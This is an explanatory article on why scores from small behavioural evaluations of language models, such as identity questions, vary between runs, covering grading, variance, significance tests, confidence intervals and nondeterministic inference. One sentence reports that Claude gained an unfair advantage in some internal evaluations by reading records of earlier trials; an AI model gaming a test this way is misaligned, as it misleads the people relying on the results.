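# Run-to-Run Variance in Small Behavioural Evaluations of Language Models

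## What a small behavioural battery measures

A behavioural battery is a short, fixed set of questions that a developer or researcher puts to a language model to find out how it behaves rather than how much it knows. The questions may concern the model's identity, its willingness to refuse harmful requests, or its tendency to agree with the user. Someone decides beforehand what counts as a success on each question, and the score is the number of successes. This score can change when the same model gets the same questions again.

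In one hypothetical case, a developer asks a model three questions about its identity, and it scores 1/3. An hour later, it scores 2/3 on the same questions, though the developer has changed nothing. In another, a team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a modest set of new examples) and asks the old and new versions the same eight questions. The old version scores 7/8 and the new one 5/8. The fine-tuning may have made the model worse, but two models with identical tendencies can also produce these scores.

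The *reference model* is the old, unchanged version, and the *candidate model* is the new version that the developer compares with it. In the hour-apart case, the developer compares the reference model with itself.

### From prompt to grade

Suppose the model in the hour-apart case is called Tern and comes from a company called Halden, both fictional. Tern's battery has three *probes*, each a single question or scenario graded as a success or failure.

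| Probe | Success if the answer | A borderline answer, and its grade |
|---|---|---|
| What are you called? | gives Tern as the model's name | "I'm an AI assistant developed by Halden": failure, no name |
| Who made you? | names Halden and no other company | "Halden, using technology from OpenAI": failure |
| Are you Claude? | denies it | "I'm an AI assistant": failure, no denial |

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) used a battery much like this one in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They asked models four questions: which AI model they were, and which version of Claude, of Gemini and of GPT they were. For any model, at least two of these questions rest on a false premise, which a model that can reliably identify itself should correct.

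In one run of the name probe, a script opens a fresh conversation and sends the question, preceded by a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) if the developer uses one. The model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, the software picks one, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. In this run, the answer is "I'm an AI assistant developed by Halden." The script passes it to the *grader*, the rule, person or model that classifies each answer as a success or failure. Here the grader is a rule that checks for the name Tern. The answer is true but doesn't contain that name, so it counts as a failure.

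The script then opens a new conversation for the maker probe, which succeeds, and another for the Claude probe, which fails. A *pass* consists of asking each probe in the battery once, in a new conversation. The *score* is the number of successes in a pass, here 1/3. In another pass an hour later, the model answers the name probe with "I'm Tern, an assistant from Halden", which succeeds. The other two grades don't change, so the score is 2/3.

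The fresh conversations matter because, within a single chat, the model reads its earlier answers before responding to the next probe, so one wrong name could lead to others. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the same isolation for larger tests, and reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by looking through the records of earlier trials. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that human subjects, by contrast, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts before answering again.

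The grader deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) wrote twelve prompts by hand around three questions: which model are you, which company developed you, and which country is the company from. Another language model graded the answers using a list of true facts about each model under test. It chose among four verdicts: a correct identity, a false one stated outright, a false one hedged or given in role-play, and no identity at all. Turning those verdicts into a yes-or-no count requires a decision about how to treat the hedged answers. When Krishna and Jain counted only outright false claims, MiniMax-M2.5 misidentified itself in 82% of conversations. Counting the hedged ones too raised the figure to 96% for the same conversations.

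### The rates behind the score

For a given model, each probe has a *success rate*, the probability that the model's answer counts as a success. This probability can't be observed directly, but repeated passes give an estimate of it. Anthropic similarly describes a model that might succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so it can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next.

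The *within-probe variance* is the variance of repeated graded answers by one model to one probe. For a success rate p, it equals p(1 − p). If Tern's success rates are 0.95 on the maker probe, 0.5 on the name probe and 0 on the Claude probe, the variances are about 0.05, 0.25 (the highest possible value) and 0, respectively. Tern fails the Claude probe every time, which may indicate a problem with the model but doesn't make its score vary between runs. On the name probe, two passes receive different grades half the time.

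Before interpreting a gap between two scores, a developer needs to know how large a gap can arise when the model hasn't changed. The *noise floor* is the gap that two measurements of one unchanged model exceed no more than 5% of the time. A measurement can be a single pass or an average over several. With single passes of a three-probe battery, the scale is very coarse because the gap can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

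A developer who keeps only the total scores also can't tell which probes changed, or how many. When a score goes from 1/3 to 2/3, one grade may have changed, or all three may have, with one success lost and two gained. If one model scores 7/8 and another scores 5/8, their grades differ on either two probes or four.

### Why batteries stay small and run once

Someone has to write each probe and decide its criterion. In its guide, Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. The borderline cases in the table suggest how much thought that takes, even for a three-word question. Anthropic also calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. That seems right for early changes, but Anthropic adds that more mature systems may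 need larger and harder sets to detect smaller effects. A battery of three or eight probes is well short of even 20.

Repeating trials takes money and time. Krishna and Jain held ten separate conversations for each of their twelve prompts, or 120 for each model that could take all of them. Each conversation included up to three follow-up questions, and a judge read the result. They also tried a smaller design with 60 conversations, most of them on the prompts that had drawn the most misidentifications. For tight budgets, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a method that estimates the performance of one fixed system from 5 trials per task, and checks it against a reference of 80 trials. But for a handful of short identity questions, expense is a weak reason not to repeat them. Twenty passes of the Tern battery produce only sixty brief answers, and Lehr and colleagues asked each of their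 four questions twenty times when they queried models through the companies' APIs.

Habit probably explains more. Many identity checks follow a quick round of fine-tuning. SWIFT's *Best Practices for Self-Cognition Fine-Tuning*, a guide to a widely available training toolkit, advertises a custom model "in just 10 minutes" and has the user query the model before training begins. In SWIFT's *Quick Start*, two settings give the model a new name and author, "swift-robot" and "swift" in the example, and the next step is to run the trained model. The documentation for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, includes the same procedure, followed by a script for testing the result. A few questions asked once seem proportionate after such a short training run. They may well be enough if the model used to answer "Qwen" every time and now answers "swift-robot", but problems arise when people use the same check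 for subtler changes.

According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, evaluation pipelines often treat language models as deterministic functions, which return the same output for the same input. If they were, a second run would add no information. This assumption suits regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. Anthropic wants regression tests for AI agents to succeed nearly 100% of the time, so that any decline signals a fault. This works for probes with success rates close to 1, but the name probe, with its rate of 0.5, would raise a false alarm on about half of its runs.

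### Three readings of one score

What does the candidate's 5/8 mean? People tend to slide between three readings, and the evidence they need is different for each.

The narrowest claim is that five of the model's eight answers met their criteria this time. This involves no estimate, so only a grading error can make it wrong. Such a record is sometimes enough, because a single false answer proves that the model can give one.

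Most developers want to know the average of the model's success rates on these eight probes. One pass estimates that average with some error from within-probe variance, and more passes make the estimate more precise. *New Report* (2026), an announcement of a publication on evaluation statistics by the US standards institute NIST, calls this average benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of questions in a test.

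A broader claim, such as "the candidate is less sure of its identity", is about how the model would answer other probes of the same kind. NIST calls this generalized accuracy. Such a claim is also subject to *question-sampling noise*, the uncertainty that comes from having chosen these probes and not other equally suitable ones. Running the same battery again doesn't reduce this noise. Wang gives an example in which the answers have no randomness. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, one model always gets the same 50 right and another always gets the same 52 right. A different draw of 100 questions would typically shift a model's total by about five, so the lead of two is no evidence that the second model is better in general.

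The two kinds of noise add up. In Wang's formulation, which applies the law of total variance, the variance of a graded answer to a randomly chosen question has two parts. With p for the success rate on a probe:

total variance = variance of p across probes + average of p(1 − p)

If a battery has three probes, each with a success rate of 0.5, none of the variance comes from differences between the probes and all 0.25 comes from changeable answers. If the rates are instead 1, 0.5 and 0, the average success rate is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.17 of it comes from differences between the probes and only 0.08 from changeable answers. Repeated passes of the second battery will give much steadier scores, but its result depends far more on which probes were chosen. NIST found this contrast in real data. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about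 simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but they varied more from one table question to another.

Wang would set question-sampling noise aside only when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with a published question list. Identity probes fit that exception better than most test questions do, because users really do type "who made you?" and a team comparing two versions of a model on the same eight probes may care about exactly those eight. The exception no longer applies once the team says that the model "knows who it is". Whether such a claim holds up can depend on which wordings were tested. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite made an outright false identity claim every time on two of Krishna and Jain's twelve prompts and never on seven. NIST also cautions that two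 models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### What could have moved the score within the hour

The developer with 1/3 and then 2/3 has at least three explanations to choose from, and they can be true together.

The difference may be due to chance in the answers. If so, Tern's success rates were the same at both hours, and the name probe happened to come out differently the second time.

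The hosted service may have changed. Developers often use a model through a company's servers, and the company can replace the model, edit the instructions given to it or alter the software that runs it while keeping the same model name. If such a change moved the success rates themselves, the result is *drift*, a change in the rates over time rather than chance variation around fixed rates. Lehr and colleagues show how much behaviour can differ under one model name, though they compared two points of access rather than two points in time. GPT-4o identified itself consistently in OpenAI's web interface, but the ostensibly identical model in the API, queried without a system prompt, routinely accepted that it was a version of Claude.

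A difference between runs may also come from the grader. Anthropic lists non-determinism as a weakness of language-model graders, and when Krishna and Jain checked some of their judge's verdicts by hand, they found it inconsistent in separating outright false claims from hedged ones. A fixed rule gives identical answers the same grade, but it can still grade two answers differently when they mean the same thing. One test described by Anthropic rejected "96.12" because the rule expected "96.124991…".

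If the developer saved the answers, regrading both sets by hand will expose a fault in the grader. Chance and drift are harder to tell apart, because with a single pass at each hour, either could have produced the two scores.

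## How much scores move by chance alone

Suppose that Tern's success rates stay fixed, the service doesn't change, and the grader makes no mistakes, so that only chance in the answers explains the hour-apart case. With Tern's success rates of 0.95, 0.5 and 0, one pass would score 1/3 and the other 2/3 in 47.5% of pairs of passes. This percentage depends only on the success rates, whatever physical cause makes the answers vary.

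### From success rates to the variance of a score

Each run of a probe gets a grade of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Over many repeats of one probe, the average grade is the success rate p. Squaring a grade leaves it unchanged, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the average of the squared grades is also p. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the within-probe variance is p − p², or p(1 − p).

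A pass adds up the grades on n probes. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances, plus a term for each pair of grades that tend to rise or fall together. In fresh conversations, the answer to one probe can't influence the answer to another, so with fixed success rates those extra terms are zero:

variance of the number of successes in one pass = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)

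For Tern, the variance is 0.0475 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.2975, and the name probe contributes 84% of it. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the score, is about 0.55 successes.

Wang derives the same result for large benchmarks, provided the randomness acts on each question separately. Sampling a new answer to each question meets this condition, but retraining the model from a different random starting point doesn't, because one retraining can shift many answers at once. A team that fine-tunes the same model twice and gets different scores therefore can't use this formula to dismiss the difference.

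The difference between two passes has twice the variance of a single pass, because each pass varies independently by chance. For Tern, the difference has a variance of 0.595 and a standard deviation of about 0.77 successes.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

Two batteries can have the same average success rate and very different amounts of variation. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019), a review of the distribution that such sums of unequal chances follow, gives the variance in a form that shows why. With p̄ for the average rate:

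variance = n p̄(1 − p̄) − [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (pₙ − p̄)²]

The first term is the binomial variance, which applies when every probe has the same success rate. The bracket measures how far the actual rates spread around their average, and this spread reduces the variance. As the rates move apart around the same average, more of them end up near 0 or 1, where the grades hardly ever change. In the extreme case, six of a battery's eight probes always succeed and two always fail, so the average rate is 0.75 and the battery scores 6/8 every time.

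The binomial figure is thus an upper limit on the spread, and a developer who knows only the average rate can still calculate it. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) describes the general result, which the statistician Hoeffding published in 1956. For a given average rate, the number of successes is most spread out, by several criteria, when all the rates are equal.

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled each with new numbers and details 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 questions. Llama3-8B-instruct, a small model, scored between about 69% and 81% on these tests, and the paper presented such variation as noteworthy. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed this in an ICLR blog post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They calculated how much scores would vary by chance if the model were equally likely to answer each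 question correctly. For a model that scores 74 out of 100, as this one did on the original problems, the 95% interval is roughly 65% to 82%. The observed range was narrower, probably because some templates were much easier than others.

The same ICLR post also corrects an inference by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found that scores varied more as the problems got harder and took this as a sign that the models were struggling to match patterns. The variance p(1 − p) grows as the success rate p falls towards 0.5, so the extra variation follows from the lower scores and isn't separate evidence of anything. The same mistake is easy to make with behavioural batteries. If fine-tuning lowers a probe's success rate from 0.95 to 0.7, its within-probe variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.21, and the candidate looks more erratic as well as worse even though only its success rate has changed.

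Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially when models act as agents on long tasks. Adding a parameter for the extra variation markedly improved their statistical model's fit to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Independent answers with fixed success rates can't produce this extra variation, so either the answers aren't independent, the rates aren't fixed, or the statistical model has the rates wrong. The model could have them wrong because it starts from one ability figure per agent and one difficulty figure per task, which wouldn't fit an agent that is unusually good at one task. Short identity questions are very different from agentic work, but the calculations below still assume fixed rates and independent answers, and real scores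 may vary more if either assumption fails.

### Three probes

The table gives the chances for two passes of a three-probe battery under four sets of success rates. The second row uses Tern's rates, and the rates in each of the other three rows average 0.5.

| Success rates | Variance of the number of successes | 1/3 and 2/3, in either order | Any change in the score | A change of two or more successes |
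|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0 | 0.30 | 47.5% | 52% | 2% |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.43 | 41% | 58% | 9% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 28% | 69% | 22% |

In the first row, one probe always succeeds, one always fails, and the third succeeds half the time. Each pass therefore scores either 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, and two independent passes get different scores half the time.

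With rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a pass can also score 0/3 or 3/3, each with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5%. That leaves 45.5% each for 1/3 and 2/3. The chance that two passes produce one of each is 2 × 0.455 × 0.455, or 41%. When all three rates are 0.5, the scores 1/3 and 2/3 each have a probability of 3/8, and the same calculation gives 28%.

The steadiest of these batteries produces 1/3 and 2/3 most often because it can't produce any other scores. The least steady battery changes its score more often, but its changes include jumps from 0/3 to 2/3 and from 0/3 to 3/3. A single unstable probe is therefore enough to explain the hour-apart case, and no other arrangement of fixed rates explains it better.

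Even so, the same two totals can come from a much less stable model. If all three rates are 0.5, every grade differs in a third of the pairs of runs that score 1/3 and 2/3.

The two scores, 1/3 and then 2/3, are at most four times as likely under drift as under chance. They fit drift best if the name probe's success rate rose from 0 to 1 within the hour while the other two probes' rates stayed at 1 and 0, because the battery would then always score 1/3 before the change and 2/3 after it. If the rates were instead fixed at 1, 0.5 and 0, the two scores would appear in that order 25% of the time. A developer who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a change in that particular hour should now put it at no more than about 4%.

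### Eight probes

A model with an average success rate of 0.75 across eight probes scores 6/8 on average. Three sets of per-probe success rates could each produce that average.

| Success rates | Variance of the number of successes | Two passes differ by two or more | By three or more | By four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight at 0.75 | 1.5 | 38% | 14% | 4% |
| four at 1, four at 0.5 | 1.0 | 29% | 7% | 1% |
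| five at 1, one at 0, two at 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is easy to check by hand. Five certain successes and two coin tosses give a score of 5/8 a quarter of the time, 6/8 half the time and 7/8 a quarter of the time. Two passes differ by two only if one scores 5/8 and the other 7/8, which has probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 12.5%.

A gap of two or more successes is therefore three times as likely in the first row as in the last, though the average rate is the same. The last row is probably the most realistic for identity questions. In Krishna and Jain's tests of Seed-2.0-Lite, nine of the twelve prompts produced an outright false claim either every time or never. But a single pass can't show which row applies, since 7/8 is an ordinary score in all three.

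The gap between 7/8 and 5/8 is unremarkable in every row. The noise floor for single passes is three successes in the first two rows and two in the last, so a gap of two never exceeds it. A team that worries only when the newer version does worse can halve the percentages, because chance is equally likely to favour either pass. Even then, the steadiest battery produces a false alarm in one comparison out of sixteen.

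### Testing 7/8 against 5/8

These calculations used assumed success rates, but a team with only one pass from each model doesn't know the true rates. Two standard tests don't require them. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models' true success rates are the same. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

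Fisher's exact test uses only the two scores. The reference model and the candidate gave sixteen answers between them, of which twelve succeeded and four failed. If the models are alike, it's a matter of luck which model the four failures fell to. There are 1,820 ways to choose four failures from sixteen answers:

| Split of the twelve successes | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 784 |
| 7 and 5, either way round | 896 |
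| 8 and 4, either way round | 140 |

A split at least as uneven as 7 and 5 occurs in 1,036 of the 1,820 ways, so the two-sided p-value, which counts differences in either direction, is 0.57. This is higher than any figure in the eight-probe table because the test holds the total at twelve. Two scores that add up to twelve can't differ by one, so the smallest gap other than zero is two.

Fisher's test treats all sixteen grades as interchangeable, even though some probes are easier than others. The paired sign test compares the models probe by probe. It ignores probes on which both models got the same grade and counts how many of the others each model scored higher on.

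The sign test suits a fixed battery well. Suppose both models have the same success rate p on a certain probe. The probability that the reference succeeds and the candidate fails is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. A disagreement is therefore equally likely to go either way, whatever p is. The disagreements then behave like tosses of a fair coin, even if success rates differ widely from probe to probe.

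A reference score of 7/8 and a candidate score of 5/8 can arise in two ways. If the candidate fails the probe that the reference failed and two others, the models disagree on two probes, and the reference passes both. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so p = 0.5. If the candidate passes the probe that the reference failed, but fails three that the reference passed, the models disagree on four probes, of which the reference passes three and the candidate one. Four coin tosses split at least that unevenly in 10 of 16 possible sequences, so p = 0.625.

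Software often replaces the exact count with a shortcut based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). It divides the difference in wins by the square root of the number of disagreements to get a number of standard deviations. Wang shows that the results match those of the bootstrap, another popular method, which resamples the questions. The match depends on having many disagreements. With two or four, the shortcut gives p-values of about 0.16 and 0.32, where the exact values are 0.5 and 0.625.

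A single pass of three probes can't produce a significant difference. The most extreme outcome is 3/3 against 0/3, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.1 and the sign test gives p = 0.25. With eight probes and a reference score of 7/8, the candidate would have to fall to 2/8 to reach significance in Fisher's test. The sign test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. If fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 on every one of eight probes, Fisher's test with one pass from each model would detect the drop only 22% of the time, and the sign test 7% of the time. A team that reads p = 0.57 as "no regression" is relying on a test that would usually miss a regression this large. Nor does p = 0.57 mean that there is a 57% chance that the models are the same, because the p-value is calculated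 on the assumption that they are.

The sign test performs poorly here because the battery is so small. Comparing models question by question usually makes differences easier to detect, and Wang recommends it for benchmarks of normal size. But with only eight probes, the models disagree on so few that even a lopsided split could easily be due to chance. Repeated passes provide more answers on each probe and also allow tests on single probes.

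### Where the usual error bars go wrong

Many evaluation reports use error bars in place of a test. The common recipe takes the proportion of successes, p̂, in N answers and adds a margin on both sides:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this recipe when N is large. Under the theorem, an average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The result is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole procedure, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage.

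Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured that coverage on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of graded answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in all. They then built intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

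The CLT intervals missed the true rate too often at every evaluation size. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage falls further with fewer questions. Part of the shortfall comes from the formula. When a model gets every answer right or every answer wrong, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which misses the true rate. If the true rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, all four possible scores on a three-question evaluation are equally likely, so half of these evaluations end in 0/3 or 3/3 and coverage can't exceed 50%. The same argument caps coverage at 82% for ten questions.

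Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in published results as in simulations. When they computed CLT intervals for a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. Bootstrap intervals also did badly in the simulations, since resampling three identical grades can only produce the same three grades.

The normal rule has a second weakness, which would remain even if a developer knew the variance exactly. Scores on a small battery change in whole successes, while the normal distribution is continuous. In the last row of the eight-probe table, five rates are 1, one is 0 and two are 0.5. The variance of the gap between two passes is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its standard deviation is one success and the rule's threshold of 1.96 standard deviations is 1.96 successes. By the normal rule, an unchanged model should exceed that threshold 5% of the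 time, but it produces a gap of two successes 12.5% of the time. For the other two rows, the same rule gives false alarm rates of 7% and 4%. The error is small when all eight rates are 0.75 and considerable when only two probes can change, which is likely to be more common in a behavioural battery.

For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which still uses the normal approximation. It includes every candidate value of the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed proportion, where the standard deviation is calculated from the candidate value. It therefore never shrinks to a point or extends outside the range from 0 to 1.

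The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a description of which success rates seemed plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. After S successes in N answers, the updated description is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval contains the middle 95% of it. Both methods came close to 95% coverage at all sample sizes. When the true rates clustered in one region, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

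The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, consists of the rates that an exact binomial test wouldn't reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. They also consider intervals from Fisher's test too wide. When they used that test to estimate the ratio of two models' odds of success, the interval was infinitely wide in 43.5% of comparisons with three questions and 17% of those with ten.

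### Intervals for 1/3, 2/3, 5/8 and 7/8

| Score | CLT | Wilson | Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.20 to 0.87 | 0.06 to 0.79 | 0.01 to 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.81 |
| 2/3 | 0.13 to 1.20 | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| 5/8 | 0.29 to 0.96 | 0.31 to 0.86 | 0.24 to 0.91 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| 7/8 | 0.65 to 1.10 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.47 to 0.997 | 0.52 to 0.97 |

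Three of the four CLT intervals include impossible success rates. The other methods give fairly similar intervals, which are very wide. A score of 1/3 is compatible with true success rates from under 10% to about 80%, and a score of 7/8 is compatible with rates from just over 50% to nearly 100%.

These intervals treat the answers as binomial. If the eight probes were a random sample from a large pool of suitable questions, each answer would have the same overall chance of success, and the interval would describe the average rate across the pool. The intervals are generally too wide for the model's average rate on these eight probes alone, because unequal rates make the score vary less than a binomial count. For example, the battery with five rates at 1, one at 0 and two at 0.5 has a true average of 0.75 and can only score 5/8, 6/8 or 7/8. The Wilson interval for each of those scores contains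 0.75, so its coverage on that battery is 100% rather than 95%.

Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether two models differ, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate of the difference. The simplest version puts a separate uniform prior on each model's rate and calculates the probability that one rate is higher. If the reference model scores 7/8 and the other model scores 5/8, there is an 85% probability that the reference model has the higher rate. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from about −0.18 to 0.56.

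That 85% sounds much stronger than Fisher's 0.57, although both come from the same sixteen answers. Part of the difference is that they measure different things, but the prior also matters. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham, who showed in 1969 that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extremely cautious priors, which in effect assume perfect performance by one model and the worst possible by the other. Uniform priors are less extreme, but they treat the two success rates as unrelated and give no weight to the possibility that nothing has changed, which is often the most plausible one after light fine-tuning or none at all.

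In the hour-apart case, the developer hadn't changed the model, yet the same calculation for 1/3 followed by 2/3 gives a 76% probability that the success rate went up. When two models answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a version that allows for correlation between their answers, but it still starts with a separate uniform prior for each model's success rate. A team that uses either version on a small battery should treat 76% or 85% as a modest shift from the 50% it started with.

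## Why identical prompts get different answers and grades

For each *token* (a word or word fragment) in an answer, the model calculates a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities and picks one token at random according to them. In a short battery, this random choice usually causes most of the chance variation.

### From logits to an answer

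The software computes the probabilities with a formula called softmax. With z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits, and T for the temperature, a setting that developers can often choose:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / [e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …]

A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the likeliest token becomes likelier still. When only two tokens are plausible, their probabilities depend only on the gap d between their logits:

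probability of the token with the higher logit = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose Halden made Tern by fine-tuning an older model called Plover, which is also fictional. When Tern has written "My name is", the two plausible next tokens are "Tern" and "Plover", and the logit for "Tern" is 0.4 higher.

| Temperature | "Tern" | "Plover" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
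| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest logit.

This one token usually determines the grade. The model calculates the next logits from the text so far, including its own words, so an answer that begins "My name is Plover" will probably go on to name Plover's maker. Sometimes the model has more than one chance to give an accepted answer. After "I'm", Tern might continue with its name 40% of the time and with "an AI assistant" 60% of the time, and one in six of the "AI assistant" answers might add "called Tern". The success rate is the total probability of all the answers that the grader accepts, here 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.

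The success rate therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model. A developer who tests the reference model at temperature 1 and the candidate at 0.5 could find a difference of nine percentage points even if the two models are identical.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repetition

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where there is no random choice left. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15% between runs. When they ran one of the models on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. They suspected that the variation came from the software that companies use to serve many customers at once, but they couldn't inspect it.

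Computers store logits, and the numbers used to compute them, with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds two 4s to 1000. If it adds them one at a time, each sum of 1004 rounds back to 1000. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Other people's requests can change that order. A server processes many requests together in a batch, because graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when doing many calculations at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. If a batch contains one request, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processing units, which calculate a + b and c + d at the same time and then combine the results. If the batch contains four requests, both units are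 already busy, so each handles whole requests and adds the numbers in sequence, starting with a + b, then adding c, then d. For the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the three-digit computer would get 1010 in the small batch and 1000 in the large one. The errors in a real model are usually much smaller, but they can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

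*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identified changing batch size as the main reason that hosted models give different answers at temperature 0. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave results that matched to the last bit, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received the same set of requests would also give the same outputs. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so to the user the rounding varies unpredictably with traffic. Traffic also changes over the day, though this alone doesn't show that success rates do.

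Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where they gave Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

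The count of 80 would alarm a developer more than it should, because Queens is part of New York City and a grader that checked Feynman's birthplace would probably have given all 1,000 texts the same grade. Most identity answers are also far shorter than 102 tokens. But this was only one prompt and one model, and a short answer can diverge at its first word if two tokens are nearly tied there.

The company then replaced the model's kernels (the small programs that run individual operations on a GPU) with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

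That consistency makes processing slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels and 42 seconds after the company improved one of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which describes the same approach in a widely used serving program, reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. For larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce per second by up to 74%. Their own system pads batches to a fixed size while the model generates its answers, which lets it keep most of the fast standard kernels. It was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant approach.

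Deterministic output can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request for deterministic output forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests this slowdown may be why deterministic serving is largely confined to debugging and verification. Developers testing a hosted model can't rely on temperature 0 to make outputs repeatable unless the provider documents a deterministic mode.

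### Which answers rounding can change

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to four open models, each small enough to run on a single GPU. They ran each question in batches of 2 to 16 questions, repeated each setup 50 times, and compared the probability of each token across the runs up to the point where the texts diverged.

The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantial for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size and differed little between models or GPUs.

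The softmax formula explains the pattern. Rounding moved the logits by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. When two tokens compete at temperature 1, a small change in the gap between their logits changes each token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the change in the gap. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%. Within-probe variance is also p(1 − p), so the probes that vary most through random sampling are usually the most sensitive to rounding too.

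At temperature 0, a borderline probe can get different answers if rounding reverses the order of the two leading tokens. If Tern's name leads Plover's by 60% to 40%, rounding would have to move each probability by ten percentage points to do this. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, only about 1% of tokens varied by as much as five points across the 50 runs. Most of those tested tokens had probabilities near 0, so the figure understates how often contested tokens move that much. Still, a 60/40 split would probably give the same name almost every time, while a 51/49 split could give either name, depending on traffic.

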